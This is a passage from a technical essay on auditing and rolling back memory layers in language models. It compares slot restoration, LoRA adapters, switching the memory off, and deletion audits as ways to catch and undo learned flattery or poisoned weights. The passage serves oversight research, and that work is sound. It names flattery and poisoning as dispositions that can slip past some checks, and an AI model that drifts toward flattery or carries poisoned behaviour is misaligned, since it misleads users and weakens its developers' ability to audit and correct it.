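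A separate memory could be worth having even if it holds dispositions, because developers can see which slots changed and restore their old values. Wu makes this case for phrase tables, whose rows developers can inspect, version and roll back without changing the rest of the model. Saving the old values takes little storage for a memory layer too. If a training step changes 500 slots with 1,024 numbers each, the old values take up about one megabyte at two bytes per number.

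Wu's further claim that LoRA offers nothing similar is too strong, because a developer who keeps a LoRA adapter separate from the original weights can save old versions of it or remove it. Slots allow finer control, since a developer can restore the 500 slots changed in one bad step and keep most of what the model learned elsewhere.

Inspecting changed slots one at a time may reveal little. In the example with d and eᵢ, each change has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the shared vector d, but the average of 500 changes has a similarity of about 0.99 because the parts about poems and tax mostly cancel. An auditor could average the changes from a period of learning, add that average to the original table's values and see how the model's replies change. This would miss a disposition that takes a different form in each subject, so the auditor should also compare the model's replies with the old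 and new tables on the same conversations.

Abbas and colleagues propose that an auditor measure the share of requests on which an updated system chooses a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. They point out that this can't detect a change in the content of an answer. The measure would therefore miss a shift toward flattery if the system still answered the same requests.

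Reversing a change works best when writes don't depend on each other. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a small store that adds five facts together in one memory vector. Subtracting one fact cut its recall from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four was 84.1%. A program can recompute each fact's exact contribution to that store from the original text. Changes made by sparse memory finetuning are harder to reverse, because each step depends on the values that earlier steps left behind. If a bad step and a later good step changed the same slot, subtracting the bad change leaves the good one in place, but training fitted it to values that included the bad change. Restoring the whole table to an earlier version avoids this, but loses everything the model has learned since.

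The memory is harder to switch off in some designs than in others. Removing the table that Lin and colleagues used would damage the model, much as switching off Engram did. Gupta and colleagues added their memory beside the original feed-forward layers and left the other weights unchanged in training, so setting the multiplier on the memory's output to zero restores the original assistant exactly. A developer could run a sample of requests with the memory on and off and look for differences that the new facts don't explain.

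Restoring the table doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that deleting a record leaves traces in summaries and finetuned weights, and that bad behaviour can persist long afterwards. It adds that few studies address rollback or secure deletion. For facts, *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) checks for such traces by deleting an entry from an external database and testing whether the model can still answer from its weights. A similar test for flattery would restore the old slots, then check both the model and any notes it wrote while the changed slots were active.

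Written memories remain easier to check than slots. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if a model stores what it learns as text, a filter can examine what the model retained. With slots, the filter can examine only the training text. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) says that poisoned weights may be harder to inspect and reverse than a poisoned database entry, and may do wider damage. It still recommends different controls for each and doesn't assume that one is safer. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that memories of how to do things can preserve unsafe ways of working, and this applies to written procedures too.

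A memory layer also loses the benefit that *Memory as Metabolism* values most, the ability to move a memory to a newer model. Its keys and values fit one model's internal state, so the owner would have to keep the original text and train a new table on it for the newer model. That table might pick up different dispositions from the same facts.
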